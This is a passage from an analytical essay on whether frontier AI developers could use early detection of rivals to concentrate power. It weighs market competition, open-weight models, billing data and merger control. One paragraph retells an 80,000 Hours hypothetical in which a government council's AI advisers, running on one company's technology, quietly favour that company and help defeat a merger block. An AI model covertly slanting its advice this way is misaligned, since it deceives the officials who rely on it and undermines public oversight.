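A company can dominate a market without having much power over people's lives. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even if others resist. They count a concentration of power as extreme only if it has three components:

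- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power.
- The group uses it to severely disempower most people.
- The arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Early detection could concentrate power mainly through "entrenched superiority", one of the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs list. In the past, rival countries or companies often displaced leaders, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI could prevent this by leaving every rival behind. Early detection could have the same result if the leader bought or blocked rivals before they became strong. It could also make society more dependent on one company's technology, because fewer alternatives would survive.

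Detection contributes less to the other two components. A company must already be powerful to buy or block many challengers, and removing a start-up doesn't in itself disempower the public. Similar software could do more direct harm if a government used it to find critics and organizers early. Stead and Hobbs treat such surveillance as a form of political disempowerment.

80,000 Hours describes an imaginary company, Apex AI, that gains extreme power without needing to detect rivals early. Apex is the first to automate AI research, but its competitors are well known and close behind. It uses its lead to win seats on a government council that controls American AI development. The council's AI advisers, which run on Apex's technology, quietly favour the company. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with another large developer, the council's forecasts of economic collapse help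 defeat the proposal. The scenario is deliberately stylized, but each step depends on Apex's lead and its influence over officials.

Companies today are far from this kind of dominance. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP. It also expects the powerful to use their advantage to stay in power. If one developer did pull far ahead, small challengers with new ideas might be among the few remaining threats to it, so finding them early would be worth much more than it is today.

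### Reasons to expect competition to last

Predictions of concentration at the frontier have been wrong before. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek (2023) found in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. By November 2024, according to their revised paper, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

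Chinese developers have since come closer too. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg Intelligence report on LiveBench, a test of general ability. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on another index in October, three points behind the best American model.

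In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Both accounts can be right, since a small difference in test scores can take many months to close, and a test that nearly every leading model does well on is a poor measure of how they handle harder work. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, also warns that rankings change and that China's AI industry may not make a profit until 2030.

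Even so, a free model that is nine months behind limits what a leader can charge. Buying its maker wouldn't remove it, because other people already have copies. The leader has even less power if customers can switch between models. Korinek and Vipra add that AI models have weaker network effects than social networks, since one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT.

However, today's close competition may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also competed fiercely for years and lost a lot of money, until only one or a few survived and began to earn large profits.

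### When early detection would matter

Early detection could help to concentrate power at the frontier if four conditions held:

1. **One developer has a clear lead.** In the textbook model, a monopolist gains 56 by keeping out a second firm that would earn 44, so buying it is worthwhile even without a private signal. With four established developers, the same calculation gives 5 and 11. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too close for any of them to be in the monopolist's position.
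2. **Open-weight models are far behind.** If a free model will match the leader's current one within nine months, removing a challenger buys the leader less than a year without that competition. If the gap were three years, it would buy much more.
3. **The leader has data that nobody else has.** This condition is the closest to being met, because of the developers' billing records, although customers who use several suppliers make each developer's view less complete.
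4. **Merger control is weak.** Hire-and-license deals already escape review in some places. The EU's Digital Markets Act is also slow for this purpose, because Korinek and Vipra note that a company must meet its criteria for three years before the strictest rules apply. xAI went from its founding to the top three in less than half that time.

The first two conditions would probably arise together. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a leader that keeps its best models to itself could pull away from its closest competitors and from open-weight developers at the same time. Governments would then have little time to strengthen merger control, so they would need to act while several developers are still close to the leader.
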